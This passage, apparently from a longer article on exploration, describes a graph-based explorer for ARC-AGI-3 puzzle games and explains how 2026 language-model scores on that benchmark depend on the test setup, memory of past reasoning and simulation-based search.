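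GLANCE made a larger difference on some tasks when the underlying learning algorithm was weaker. With a version of PPO that treats each turn as one action, GLANCE raised average success in simulated robot tasks from 25% to 66%. The agent learned to place and stack objects, which it had never managed without the bonus. It still never learned to use the drawer, and its navigation score fell slightly. GLANCE also helped with denser rewards, raising the overall score from 0.81 to 0.86 when the agent received additional rewards for good reasoning.

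### Mapping a game as a graph

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and the only feedback is completing a level. In late 2025, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, tried six preview games with a program that uses no language model and no training. It works as follows:

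1. It divides the image into patches of a single colour and hides anything that looks like a status bar.
2. It stores each distinct image as a node in a graph and each action as a link to the image that follows.
3. It ranks possible clicks by how much the patch looks like a button, using size, shape and colour.
4. It tries an untested high-priority action in the current state. If there are none left, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one.
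5. When no such state is within reach, it moves on to lower-priority actions.

Hiding the status bar matters because the bar shows the number of steps remaining, much like MiniHack's step counter. The routes back to earlier states also matter. A version that preferred untested actions but didn't travel back solved only four levels of one game, while the full program solved seven.

Rudakov and colleagues compared the methods on the three private games, with 4,000 actions per game. Their program solved 10 levels, compared with 6 for random play and 5 for a system in which GPT-4.1 wrote code to play the games. In longer runs, with up to 96,000 actions per game, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It had difficulty with later levels that have very large numbers of states, and it requires that the same action in the same visible state always have the same result.

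### What changed in 2026

When the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model still scored only 0.50%, as Brian Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

That score depends on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

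ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. A player who has worked out what a button does doesn't need to press it in every state, so the model could solve a level without visiting most of its states. ARC Prize adds that brute-force methods still need many more actions than people do.

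In games like these, general knowledge and reasoning can replace much of the systematic coverage that a novelty bonus encourages. In the 2025 result, a simple explorer beat GPT-4.1, but this no longer holds for the best models. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, however, because Rudakov and colleagues used six preview games and counted only levels, while the full benchmark also counts actions.

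Knowledge alone doesn't explain the new scores either. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter, with the same prior knowledge in both. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6, which did far better when it retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. A model has to remember what it has tried, and the explorer uses its graph for the same purpose.

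A model can also search systematically in a simulation instead of in the game itself. In a separate test where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote simulations of the games, search algorithms, and planners. For a maze with guards, it built one solver for navigation and others for combat and moving patrols. Searching a simulation uses no actions in the game, but it works only if the model has inferred the rules correctly. This is easier in the ARC-AGI-3 games than in many real tasks, since their rules are deterministic and each level has a fixed goal. The scores measure how a trained model explores and are not evidence of whether a novelty bonus was used in its training.
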